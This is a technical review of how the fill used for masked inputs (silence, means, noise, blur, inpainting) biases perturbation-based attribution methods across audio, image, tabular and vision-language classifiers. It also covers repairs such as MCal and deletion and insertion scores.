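Two lists of three segments chosen at random would share about seven segments in total over eight excerpts, so most pairs of fills agree little better than chance. The two clear exceptions are zero with the excerpt's mean and the two minima with each other, and the fills in each of these pairs put similar sound into the gaps. Eight excerpts from four songs is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with zero being an average level rather than silence.

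The larger comparison covered 800 Jamendo excerpts and 1,000 RWC excerpts, with four fills and zero as the reference. The paper plots how many of the three listed segments stayed the same but gives no averages. Filling with the excerpt's mean agreed best with zero. Their lists rarely had nothing in common, although for time segments in Jamendo they fairly often shared only one segment. The excerpt's minimum and noise agreed less well with zero, and the lists from noise and zero often shared no segments.

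Comparing top-three lists probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers note that most 1.6-second excerpts contain singing throughout or not at all. Ten slices of one held note may have almost equal weights, so a tiny change in the weights could replace the whole list. The experiment also can't show which fill is right. Mishra and colleagues later tested that with spliced recordings. Praher and colleagues found that different fills gave similar results in their own tests, so the sensitivity may not always be this large.

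### Fully masked clips

García-Peguinho and colleagues used three general sound classifiers trained on AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with labels for 527 classes of sound. The classifiers return a separate probability for each class, because rain, speech and a dog can all occur in one clip. Two are versions of a convolutional network from *PANNs* (Kong, Cao and colleagues, 2019), trained on 1.9 million clips. They differ only in whether the training used SpecAugment's random masking. The third is the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), trained with SpecAugment. The researchers tested all three on 1,100 clips, 50 from each of 22 classes such as bagpipes, thunder and whispering.

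The experiments used three fills. "Zero" is real silence, because the fills are inserted before the logarithm. "Mean" holds each frequency at its average magnitude over the clip. "Noise" gives each frequency random magnitudes, scaled by the same average. The mean and noise fills have the same expected energy at every frequency, so they differ mainly in that the mean is steady while the noise fluctuates.

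The table shows what the classifiers returned when the fill covered the entire clip. Each cell gives the most common top class, its mean probability, and the number of clips for which it came first.

| Classifier | Zero | Mean | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence, 0.61 (1,100) | Mains hum, 0.69 (857) | White noise, 0.47 (969) |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence, 0.33 (1,100) | Buzzer, 0.22 (273) | White noise, 0.34 (618) |
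| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music, 0.19 (1,100) | Sine wave, 0.51 (295) | Static, 0.23 (348) |

Most of these answers are reasonable descriptions of the fill. A spectrum that never changes does resemble mains hum, the drone of electrical equipment.

Silence is the same for every clip, but the other two fills keep the clip's average spectrum. With the mean fill, AST usually returned "Mains hum" for frying food, with a probability of 0.83, and "Sine wave" for owls, with 0.39. An owl's hoot has most of its energy in a few frequencies, so a steady version of it is close to a pure tone. A fully masked owl clip therefore still contains some information about the owl. Scores with this fill can only measure what the recording adds to its own average spectrum, and each clip has a different baseline.

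### Equal odds as a standard of neutrality

García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that all three fills carry information. By their standard, a fill without information would give every class a probability of 0.5, or a log-odds of zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proposes a similar standard for images, an input for which the model's final outputs are all null. It argues that what counts as empty depends on the model and its training data, and notes a trade-off between achieving null outputs and staying close to the training data.

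Null outputs mean different things for different classifiers. In an image classifier that chooses one of 1,000 classes, null outputs give each class a probability of 0.1%. In an audio classifier with 527 separate yes-or-no outputs, they give each class a probability of 50%, so the neutral clip would be expected to contain about 264 kinds of sound. Real clips have two or three labels on average, based on the mean average precision of 0.005 that Kong and colleagues give for random guessing, since a random guesser's precision for a class equals the share of clips with that label.

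A model with no evidence should arguably predict each sound according to how common it is. AudioSet has over 900,000 training clips each for speech and music, but only tens for toothbrushes. The log-odds would then be close to 0 for speech and around −10 for a toothbrush. These rates also depend on the training procedure. Kong and colleagues drew clips about equally from all classes, so their networks were trained on toothbrush clips far more often than those clips' share of AudioSet would suggest.

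Zero fill is nearly neutral by this second standard for the version of PANNs with SpecAugment. The network gives 0.19 to music, one of the most common classes, and at most 0.035 to every other class. By the equal-odds standard, the same output would count as strong evidence against almost every class. AST's 0.61 for silence looks far from neutral by either standard. The claim that no fill is neutral therefore depends on the equal-odds standard, but the finding that fills provoke responses of their own does not.

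The case for a baseline with an output of 0.5 is stronger when there is only one decision to make. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* defends this choice on the ground that a model at its decision boundary gives the user no information for choosing. With 527 outputs, the baseline would have to lie on 527 boundaries at once, but explaining one class requires only that class's output to be neutral. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* calls this "basic missingness" and distinguishes it from "semantic missingness", which requires a plausible input without the evidence for the class.

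These two definitions can conflict. The singing detector gave one of the eight printed excerpts, an instrumental one, a probability of 0.023, which is correct when there is no evidence of singing but far from 0.5. Detectors therefore add to the ambiguities that Tan lists, because a reference can mean either "undecided" or "nothing there". The "nothing there" reference seems more useful for finding out which parts of a clip made a detector respond, because the scores then account for the whole rise from "no" to "yes".

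### Splitting the output change in two

Masking methods rarely cover the whole clip, so García-Peguinho and colleagues also studied partial masks. They divided each spectrogram into 25 rectangular blocks and kept or removed each block at random. For each clip, they redrew the block boundaries 300 times and made 32 masks each time, for a total of 9,600 masks. With three models and three fills, this came to about 95 million masked clips.

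The output for each clip is a list of 527 log-odds, which is a point in a space with 527 dimensions. Let $v_{\text{fill}}$ be the point for the fully masked clip, $v_{\text{orig}}$ the point for the original, and $v$ the point for a partly masked clip. Write $d = v_{\text{orig}} - v_{\text{fill}}$ and $\Delta v = v - v_{\text{fill}}$. The researchers split $\Delta v$ into a part along the line from fully masked to original and a part perpendicular to that line:

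$$\tau = \frac{\Delta v\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2},\qquad d_\perp = \lVert \Delta v-\tau d\rVert$$

The dot product is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a list as a vector. $\tau$ is 0 for the fully masked clip and 1 for the original. The perpendicular part has length $d_\perp$. If the contributions of the blocks added up, $\tau$ would on average equal $\alpha$, the fraction of the spectrogram that the mask keeps.

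As an example, take a classifier with two classes, speech and white noise, and a noise fill. The original clip has log-odds of (1, −2), and the fully masked clip has (−3, 1), so $d$ = (4, −3), with a length of 5. A mask that keeps half of the clip gives (0, 1). The speech output has recovered most of the way, while the output for white noise has not moved, because there is still plenty of noise in the clip. Then:

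- $\Delta v$ = (3, 0), with a length of 3.
- $\tau$ = (3 × 4 + 0 × −3) / 25 = 0.48, so the part along the line is (1.92, −1.44), with a length of 2.4.
- The remainder is (1.08, 1.44), with a length of 1.8.

For a mask that keeps 0.5, progress along the line is 0.48, which looks ideal, but the perpendicular part is 60% as long as the total change.

In the experiment, this ratio averaged 41 to 53% for AST and 67 to 77% for the two versions of PANNs, depending on the fill. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the total, and as percentages of the total length, they add up to more than 100%. In the example, the part along the line is 80% of the total length and the perpendicular part is 60%. A ratio of 41% corresponds to 17% of the squared length, and a ratio of 77% to 59%.

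The study also tracked the log-odds of each clip's labelled class on its own. For AST with the noise fill, masks that kept about 2.5% of the spectrogram moved this output 52% of the way from its fully masked value to its original value. With the mean fill, they moved it 36% of the way. If contributions added up, these masks would restore about 2.5% of the change on average. With the noise fill, masks that kept more than three quarters of the clip pushed the output past its original value.

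These numbers are more directly relevant to attribution than the perpendicular part, because LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to this kind of output. However, these numbers need caution because most masks keep about half of the blocks, so the value at 2.5% comes from a small minority of masks. The measure also divides by the total change in the class, so clips for which full masking changes the class very little could distort an average.

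### Training with blanked spectrograms

SpecAugment can make a model more tolerant of fills. It blanks random stripes of a clip during training but keeps the clip's label, which discourages the network from treating blank stripes as evidence. In a comparison of the two versions of PANNs with zero fill, SpecAugment roughly halved the variation in the perpendicular part among masks of the same clip, from 14.6 to 7.5. It also greatly reduced that part when the mask kept little of the clip. Results with the mean and noise fills hardly changed. García-Peguinho and colleagues describe this as consistent with a learned tolerance of zero fill.

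However, the zeros used in training represent a different sound from those used in the test. *SpecAugment*'s zeros represent the average value, and this is roughly true of PANNs, which applies its training masks after normalising each mel band. The 2026 experiment inserts silence. If the network had learned to ignore the particular content that filled the masks in training, it isn't obvious why silence should benefit while the clip's mean does not.

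One possible reason is that the network learned to ignore featureless regions in general. After normalisation, both silence and the training average are fairly uniform across frequencies, whereas the clip's mean keeps the shape of the clip's spectrum. But the study compares only one pair of networks, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

Training masks are also smaller than explanation masks. The stronger speech recipe in *SpecAugment* blanks up to two groups of mel bands, each covering at most 27 of the 80 bands, and up to two stretches of time, each at most 100 frames long. Explanation masks commonly remove half the spectrogram in scattered blocks.

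Training recipes also differ in the fill they use for masks. *Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification* (2025) fills its training masks with the mean of the spectrogram and typically covers about 20% of the area. We therefore can't predict which fill a model will tolerate just from knowing that it was trained with masking. AST, which was also trained with SpecAugment, still classified a fully silent clip as silence with a probability of 0.61.

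### How LIME and KernelSHAP weight the masks

For AST, the perpendicular part generally shrank as the mask kept more of the original clip. For PANNs, it was largest when the mask kept about half. García-Peguinho and colleagues compare LIME and KernelSHAP with RISE, another masking method, which weights all masks equally. They infer that LIME is less affected on AST because it favours masks close to the original, and that KernelSHAP is less affected on PANNs because it gives little weight to masks that keep about half the clip.

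The weight of a single mask is only half of the matter, because there are far more masks that keep five of ten segments than masks that keep nine. For $n$ segments, KernelSHAP gives a mask that keeps $k$ of them the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of masks that keep $k$ segments. With ten segments, one mask that keeps nine has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. But there are 252 masks of the second kind and only ten of the first, so the total weights differ by a factor of less than three.

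The next table sums the weights over all masks of ten segments. The LIME row uses the settings of Praher and colleagues ($\sigma = 0.25$) and assumes that the software keeps or removes each segment with equal probability. The KernelSHAP row leaves out the intact clip and the fully masked clip, which the method must match exactly.

| Method | Masks that keep 0–2 segments | 3–7 segments | 8–10 segments |
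|---|---|---|---|
| RISE (equal weights) | 5.5% | 89% | 5.5% |
| LIME | under 1% | 84% | 15% |
| KernelSHAP | 31% | 39% | 31% |

LIME's weighting toward masks near the original is weak. It gives almost no weight to masks that are mostly fill, but 84% of the weight remains in the middle range, compared with 89% if all masks were weighted equally. On average, the masked clips keep about six of the ten segments. A smaller $\sigma$, or masks that remove fewer segments, would make a larger difference.

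KernelSHAP moves a lot of weight away from the middle, and half of it goes to clips that are mostly fill. This may be a good trade for PANNs. For AST, it puts more weight on the problem clips, because AST's perpendicular part was largest when little of the clip remained. Neither method is safer in general, and a user would have to measure the model's responses to choose between them. The study ran neither method, so these are predictions about exposure, not measurements of error.

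### Does displacement off the line make an attribution wrong?

García-Peguinho and colleagues point out that methods which follow a single class cannot detect the perpendicular part. This also means that the perpendicular part may have no effect on the scores for that class. Suppose each segment adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of speech, while the output for white noise varies unpredictably. The outputs will be far from the line, but a linear surrogate for speech will fit perfectly.

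Outputs can move off the line even when the fill behaves well. Suppose a clip has a dog barking in the first half and a person speaking in the second, and an ideal classifier's contributions add up exactly. Restoring the whole clip raises the log-odds of the two classes by (4, 4), and restoring only the first half raises them by (4, 0). The (4, 0) change splits into (2, 2) along the line and (2, −2) perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is 71% of the length of the (4, 0) change, which is well inside the range reported for PANNs, but here it arises only because the two halves contain different sounds.

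The same reasoning predicts how the perpendicular part should vary with the size of the mask. Let $c_i$ be the list of changes that segment $i$ adds to the log-odds, and $c_{i\perp}$ the part of it perpendicular to $d$. All the $c_i$ together make up $d$, so their perpendicular parts cancel when every segment is present. If a mask keeps each segment with probability $\alpha$, then

$$\text{average of } d_\perp^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i \lVert c_{i\perp}\rVert^2$$

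This is zero at both ends and largest at $\alpha = 0.5$. PANNs showed such a hump, which the paper links to the even mixture of fill and original sound. An ideal additive model would show one too, so the hump alone is not evidence that the fill interferes.

AST has the lowest percentages in the study, and the paper calls it the least affected of the three models, but it departs from the additive model's predictions more clearly than the other two. Its perpendicular part was generally largest when little of the clip remained, where an additive model would have almost none. Its output for the labelled class also jumped as soon as a small piece of real sound appeared. For PANNs, the better evidence of a real fill effect is that SpecAugment removed the large perpendicular part seen at low retention with zero fill.

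The researchers also examined the direction of the perpendicular part. For PANNs without SpecAugment and with zero fill, its effective number of dimensions was 8.4, out of a possible 526. A single direction accounted for 32% of the variation and stayed much the same whether the mask kept a little or a lot. In the other combinations, the effective number of dimensions was between 13 and 21. A direction shared by clips as different as frogs and sewing machines suggests that the model has a characteristic response to the fill. But a low number of dimensions is not conclusive, because the clips came from 22 classes, and displacement that reflected only their content might also occupy about 20 dimensions.

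It would also be a mistake to conclude from a small perpendicular part that the fill is harmless. The singing detector has only one output, so its responses always lie on the line and $d_\perp$ is always zero, yet Mishra and colleagues found that changing the fill changed its explanations. A large perpendicular part shows only that the model's other outputs changed in a different proportion. To find out whether the scores change, researchers have to compute them with each fill, as Bolaños and colleagues did with zeros and noise in their 2025 benchmark.

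## Image, table and text experiments, and attempts to correct for the fill

Outside audio, several groups have kept the model and the attribution method the same, changed only the baseline, and compared the resulting scores. The best-known experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used models that are now old.

### Early comparisons on images and tables

In 2020, Sturmfels and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used every baseline to rank the pixels in each of 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They then scored each ranking's faithfulness by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with an average value or a blurred copy.

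Baselines drawn from the training data or made of uniformly random colours beat most others. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also blurred the pixels. In a second test, which covered a box around the centre of the highlighted area, all baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random scores. The study did not name a best baseline.

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on five tables, including one of 50,000 card transactions and one with 561 columns of motion-sensor data. They combined six baselines with four attribution methods: integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP. The last two pass differences from a baseline backwards through a network. They used KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and the other methods to explain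 a small network with one hidden layer. They then replaced the highest-ranked columns with random noise and used the F1 score to measure how far the classifier's accuracy fell.

No baseline was best everywhere. A constant, a blurred copy of the input, Gaussian noise around the input and samples from the training data gave similar results on average. Uniform noise and the baseline furthest from the input often failed to beat a random ranking, although uniform noise had done well on photographs.

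The distribution of values may explain this difference. Pixel values are spread over most of their range, but a single extreme row can stretch the range of a table column. If most payments are below 100 euros and one is 25,000, uniform draws average about 12,500, and almost every payment lies far below its baseline. The score then depends mainly on the column's range and hardly at all on the payment being explained.

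Three of the four better baselines were also similar to each other. Haug and colleagues had standardised the continuous columns to an average of zero, so a constant baseline of zero equals each column's average, and draws from the training data have the same average. Table columns have no natural neighbours, so the researchers averaged the blurred baseline over 1,000 random column orders. This pulls each value towards the average of its row, which is also often near zero. In a linear model, these three baselines would rank the columns in nearly the same order.

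Gaussian noise around the input measures sensitivity to small changes, so its good result is hard to interpret as support for any particular idea of missing information. Higgs and colleagues similarly observe that baselines close to the current state of a physical system measure nearly the same thing as a derivative.

Tan, who proposed the maximum-entropy baseline in 2022, did find a pattern in which baselines work best. Tan tried every constant in the valid range as a baseline for integrated gradients, using small artificial tables in which only certain columns determined the label. The scores came closest to the known answer when the baseline was near the constant that left the network most undecided. However, the published curves come from explaining a row of zeros, for which a baseline of zeros must give every column a score of zero. Tan reports that other rows gave consistent results.

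The relevant pixels in the handwritten digits were unknown, so Tan used the consensus of several attribution methods in place of ground truth. The best constant again tended to follow the point of highest entropy, though less exactly for two networks in which that point was far from zero. A consensus of explanations can be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the table experiments.

### Missingness bias in image classifiers

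In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined how classifiers respond to masked photographs. They compared two networks of similar size trained on the same 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 is convolutional and needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so they blacked out the patches they wanted to remove. ViT-S, a vision transformer, converts each of 196 patches into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so they deleted the tokens of the removed patches and used no fill.

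Blacking out random patches made ResNet-50 increasingly predict "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. A grid of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. With a quarter of the image masked, the predictions that changed were largely unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour or with random colours affected ResNet-50 in much the same way as black. Blurring them produced less bias, but it did not remove all the evidence, since the researchers could still roughly recognise fully blurred photographs.

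Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, express the bias as a single number. Let $p_c$ be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ the share of masked inputs. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c\,\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose a classifier labels 50% of clean brain scans as healthy and 50% as tumours, but labels 90% of masked scans as healthy. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The bias would be about 0.02 if the classifier labelled 60% of masked scans as healthy, and zero if it labelled 50% as healthy.

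The formula compares only totals, so it misses errors that cancel. A classifier that reversed its answer for every masked scan would also have a bias of zero. The formula can also count correct behaviour as bias. If a mask covers all the singing in a clip, a good detector should answer "no singing", and its share of positive answers should fall. Similarly, if a mask covers a tumour, a good classifier should answer "healthy" more often. Sridhar and colleagues addressed this by leaving the central patches, which were most likely to contain the tumour, unmasked, but the shift towards "healthy" persisted.

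Jain and colleagues also tested how the bias affects LIME. They explained each of 10,000 photographs with each of eight fill colours, using 1,000 masks per explanation, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two, and the lists for ResNet-50 agreed little better than that. Some of the disagreement may reflect imprecise fits, since 1,000 masks are not many for estimating 196 weights.

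When tokens were deleted, the explanations for ViT-S were the same for every fill colour, because no fill colour entered the model. Deleting tokens removes the problem of choosing a fill, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct.

The main comparison changed both the network and the way of removing patches, but an additional test separated the two. ViT-S with blacked-out patches was much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite similar findings that vision transformers can keep up to 60% accuracy with 80% of the image blacked out. But the brain-scan classifier of Sridhar and colleagues was also a vision transformer, and black patches over irrelevant areas could change its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour remained visible.

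### Radar images and vision-language models

Work from 2026 extends these comparisons to other data. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one square of 32 × 32 pixels at a time and recorded how far the probability of water fell in the rest of the predicted flood. They compared five fills:

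- the lowest pixel value
- the average of the dry background
- a random constant based on the surrounding pixels
- a patch from another image
- the square's own pixels in random order

Water usually looks dark on radar, so the lowest value resembles water. Filling dry land with that value created what looked like a new pool, and the resulting maps attributed the prediction mostly to land. With the background average as the fill, water supported the prediction in some images and counted against it in others. Shuffling the pixels highlighted shorelines because it mixed the water and land within the square. The maps therefore differed in which regions mattered and in whether water supported the prediction.

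The researchers tested the rankings by removing squares in order of importance, using fills that imitated the opposite class. With the ranking from the lowest-value fill, the prediction held until they reached the water, which in several groups of images required removing more than 60% of the squares. This is good evidence against that fill. None of the other four fills was more faithful in general.

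The fill had less effect in an experiment on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, compared six ways of removing tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B. The model can also run without an image, so its answer to the question alone shows what removing the whole image should do. They measured how far each method's answers were from that one, again as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Blocking the model's access to the image tokens came closest, at 0.37. Replacing the tokens with standard or average ones gave about 1.4, and black, grey or blurred images gave 2.7 to 3.3.

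The researchers then combined the Shapley values for each question into one score, which measures how strongly the model relied on the text instead of the image. The average score over 100 questions ranged from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the method, but the ranking of the questions barely changed. The rank correlation between blocking and each alternative was at least 0.947.

This stability applies to a summary that averages over many tokens, so the scores of individual patches may vary more. Agreement was also easier to achieve because the black, grey and blurred fills replaced only image tokens, while the words of the question received the same treatment as in the blocking method. Still, the result suggests a poor fill does less damage when researchers compare whole inputs than when they compare parts of one input.

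### Repairs and their risks

Researchers have tried to reduce missingness bias at different stages, from the masked input to the final output.

| Repair | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fill | The content of the gaps | A generative model for similar data |
| Averaging over fills | The number of versions of each masked input | Many more model runs |
| Training on masked inputs | The model's weights | The weights, training data and computing time |
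| Dropping patches | How the model handles gaps | An architecture that accepts missing parts |
| Correcting the outputs | The scores for each class | Access to those scores and a set of example inputs |

In inpainting, a generative model fills a gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that replaced tumours or lesions with realistic healthy tissue. Such images resemble the training data much more than images with black squares do.

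The generator may put back the evidence that the mask removed. Suppose a singer holds one note for all of a 1.6-second clip and the mask removes the middle segment. A good generator will probably continue the note. The detector's output will then hardly change, and the removed segment will get a score near zero although it contained singing. As with conditional draws, such a score would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the detector used the segment.

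Instructing the generator to produce something else can introduce content that itself changes the classifier's output. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint important patches as the classifier's second-choice class. It repainted between 10% and 50% of the image, because with larger areas the generator often just added another object. That object can raise the output for the second class regardless of what the removed patches contained. Stable Diffusion also can't draw some classes that differ only in fine details, so the test left out images that needed them.

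*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) warns that generators may also change pixels outside the mask. That study removed objects from scenes to compare people's descriptions with those of vision-language models. To check whether the results depended on the generator, the researchers remade all 1,306 edited scenes with a second generator of a different type. The main difference between people and models remained. An attribution study could use the same check.

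Averaging over many fills makes the scores less dependent on any one of them, but the average reflects whatever is common in the data. In the flood study, Schlegel and Hänsch repeated their random fills and averaged the maps. The results resembled those from the background average, because most of the values and patches they drew were dry land. Averaging also doesn't make the individual inputs more realistic. If a classifier labels every filled image "crossword puzzle", the averaged scores will still reflect that label.

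Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 and ViT-S with half of the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet-50 could lose many more patches before its predictions changed, and its LIME explanations became distinguishable from random ones. Retraining hardly changed the behaviour of ViT-S, which suggests that deleting tokens had not disturbed the original network much.

Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors for each of the two larger networks, and it produced a different model. For example, the classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow, but a new network trained with the snow often hidden might learn the shape of the animal's head. An accurate explanation of the new network could then omit the snow, and a user would wrongly conclude that the original did not use it. This objection does not apply if the developer trains with masks from the start and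 deploys that model.

Image patches can be dropped from a vision transformer by deleting their tokens, which needs no fill and leaves the weights unchanged. Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the networks' predictions for the other objects stayed the same. ViT-S with deleted tokens was more consistent than ResNet-50 with black patches.

Token deletion works only for suitable architectures, and the segments have to fit the tokens. When a segment covered part of a patch, the researchers deleted the whole patch and so removed more than they intended. Convolutional networks need deeper changes to suppress the influence of masked regions, which Balasubramanian and Feizi tried to do. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer also splits its input into patches, so it would be a natural model for testing token deletion in audio.

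A model that accepts missing values may still respond to them in a biased way. Sridhar and colleagues tested XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and can handle missing values itself. On two of their three tables, this built-in handling produced more bias than filling in averages.

### MCal: correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues published their own repair, MCal, at the ICLR conference in 2026. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked input, MCal replaces it with

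$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

For $m$ classes, $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants. Suppose a masked brain scan gets a logit of 2 for "healthy" and 1 for "tumour", which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If $W$ leaves the logits unchanged and $b$ is (−1, 1), the corrected logits are 1 and 2, and the probabilities become 27% for "healthy" and 73% for "tumour".

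To fit the map, the software needs pairs of clean and masked inputs, but no correct labels:

1. Run the model on a clean input $x$ and note its top class, $c(x)$.
2. Mask the input to get $x'$, and run the model on that.
3. Adjust $W$ and $b$ to make the corrected output for $x'$ favour $c(x)$.

The last step minimises the cross-entropy, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{average of } -\log P_{c(x)}\big(Wf(x')+b\big)$$

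Here $f(x')$ is the list of logits for the masked input, and $P_{c(x)}$ is the corrected probability of the class the model chose for the clean input. This objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best affine map. The researchers used 5,000 steps, and each run in their timing tests took at most five seconds.

The bias usually varies with the amount of masking, so they recommend a separate map for each masking rate. For images they fitted one map at each sixteenth from 0/16 to 15/16, and for text and tables one at each tenth from 0/10 to 9/10. For each masked input from an explanation method, the software applies the map with the nearest rate.

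#### Results on medical data

The tests covered eight medical datasets:

| Data | Model | Fill |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, chest X-rays, breast tissue | Vision transformer | Black patches |
| Two sets of medical exam questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The string "UNKWORDS" for each removed word |
| Intensive-care, breast-cancer and fetal heart-rate tables | XGBoost | The column's average |

The researchers compared MCal with alternative fills, retraining, architectural changes and two simpler output corrections. MCal often had the lowest bias, even compared with the more demanding repairs. Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.00067. On the other datasets, it left a bias of about 0.02 to 0.03 for images, 0.15 to 0.17 for text and 0.006 for tables. For two equally common classes, a bias of 0.17 corresponds to a shift from 50/50 to about 78/22.

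The comparison with retraining gave MCal an advantage, because MCal had a separate map for every masking rate, whereas the retrained model learned from inputs in which each part had a 50% chance of removal. With 16 patches, only about one such input in 4,000 has exactly 15 patches masked. A single MCal map for all rates typically did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tables, retraining sometimes also beat the version of MCal with separate maps.

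The way MCal is fitted also makes a low bias likely. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to each constant in $b$ is zero, which requires

$$\text{average of } P_c\big(Wf(x')+b\big) = p_c$$

On the fitting data, the average corrected probability of each class therefore equals that class's share of the clean predictions. With one map per rate, this holds at every rate. The bias need not be exactly zero, because its formula counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities, but the two quantities are closely related. Temperature scaling, one of the simpler corrections, could not change this bias because it divides all logits by the same positive number, which never changes the top class.

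Accuracy is better evidence that MCal recovers useful information, because matching the class shares wouldn't by itself make individual answers correct. In the tests shown, on brain scans, one set of exam questions and the intensive-care table, the corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate at every masking rate. This supports the researchers' view that much of the bias is a shallow distortion of the outputs and that the model still extracts useful evidence from masked inputs.

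#### Effects on explanations

Sridhar and colleagues also ran LIME and SHAP on the brain-scan model with a single MCal map. They kept only the top-ranked patches and measured how much confidence the model lost. The corrected model lost less, which they interpret as a better ranking. But MCal is fitted to restore the original answer from masked inputs, so the corrected model could lose less confidence even if the ranking stayed the same.

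For explanations of logits, part of the correction can't affect the ranking. Shapley values are linear in the output being explained, so a single map gives each class a weighted mixture of the original logits' scores, and the constants in $b$ cancel. If there is instead one map per rate, but only $b$ varies and $W$ leaves the logits unchanged, the correction adds the same amount to all masked inputs with the same number of missing segments. Every segment's Shapley value then shifts equally.

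For example, if the correction adds 3 to the log-odds of a tumour for a fully masked scan and nothing for the intact scan, the score of each of the 16 patches falls by 3/16, or about 0.19. A patch with a score of 0.10 drops to −0.09 and appears to be evidence against a tumour, but the order of the patches stays the same. The order can change only if the correction acts through $W$ or the explanation is of probabilities, which are not linear in the logits.

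In one of the researchers' examples, an exam question explained with GPT-4o-mini, the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance and "suprapubic" lost some. Hematuria was a relevant symptom, so the change looks sensible, but the researchers note that medical experts would still have to confirm it.

#### What the correction can get wrong

MCal is fitted to reproduce the answer for the unmasked input, whatever the mask covered. If the mask hides the entire tumour, the target is still "tumour". MCal's map can't distinguish these masks from others, so it applies a compromise that suits the average case. It may therefore raise the tumour probability of scans in which the tumour is hidden, and so understate the importance of the patches that showed it.

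The corrected model can also differ from the original on unmasked inputs. For these, the target is the model's own top class, so multiplying all logits by a larger number always reduces the loss. Fitting can therefore push that class's probability from 0.95 towards 1, depending on when training stops. A user who wants to explain the original 0.95 should check that the corrected model still returns it for the unmasked input.

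The size of $W$ limits MCal when there are many classes. Each map has $m^2+m$ numbers, which is 20 for the four classes of brain scans but 278,256 for the 527 sound classes of AudioSet. A map that large would overfit with too few examples. Sridhar and colleagues suggest penalising large weights or adjusting each logit separately. The second option would take 1,054 numbers for AudioSet. Sound classifiers with independent yes-or-no outputs would also need a different loss, because MCal's loss is designed for inputs with exactly one class. A singing detector has only two classes, so it would be much easier to correct, but the published tests include no audio.

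## Scores that delete or restore input, and their dependence on the fill

Most papers test attributions without ground truth. The usual reason, given by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, is that if we knew which inputs mattered to the model, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance. *Rethinking explanation evaluation under the retraining scheme* (2026) still cites the lack of true explanations as the reason researchers change the input and observe the output instead.

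Human annotations are a poor substitute for ground truth, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, which a hand-drawn box around the car leaves out. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) therefore introduced two scores, deletion and insertion, that need only the model and the explanation.

### How the scores work

For a clip with ten segments, the deletion score takes five steps:

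1. Rank the segments from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Run the model on the intact clip and record the output for the class.
3. Replace the top-ranked segment with the fill and record the output again.
4. Continue down the ranking until the fill covers the whole clip.
5. Plot the outputs against the fraction of the clip removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

If $f_k$ is the output after $k$ of $n$ steps, the area is

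$$A=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

A small area is better because it means the output fell early. Insertion starts from the fully masked clip and restores the segments in the same order, so a large area is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each score. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred photograph, because an oval region restored to a plain canvas might look like a balloon. Blurring also raised the insertion scores of all the methods they compared. For deletion, they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained.

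The same paper introduced the RISE masking method, which scores a pixel by the model's average output over random masks that keep it. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. However, RISE darkens pixels to zero when it computes an explanation, which is the same fill the deletion test uses.

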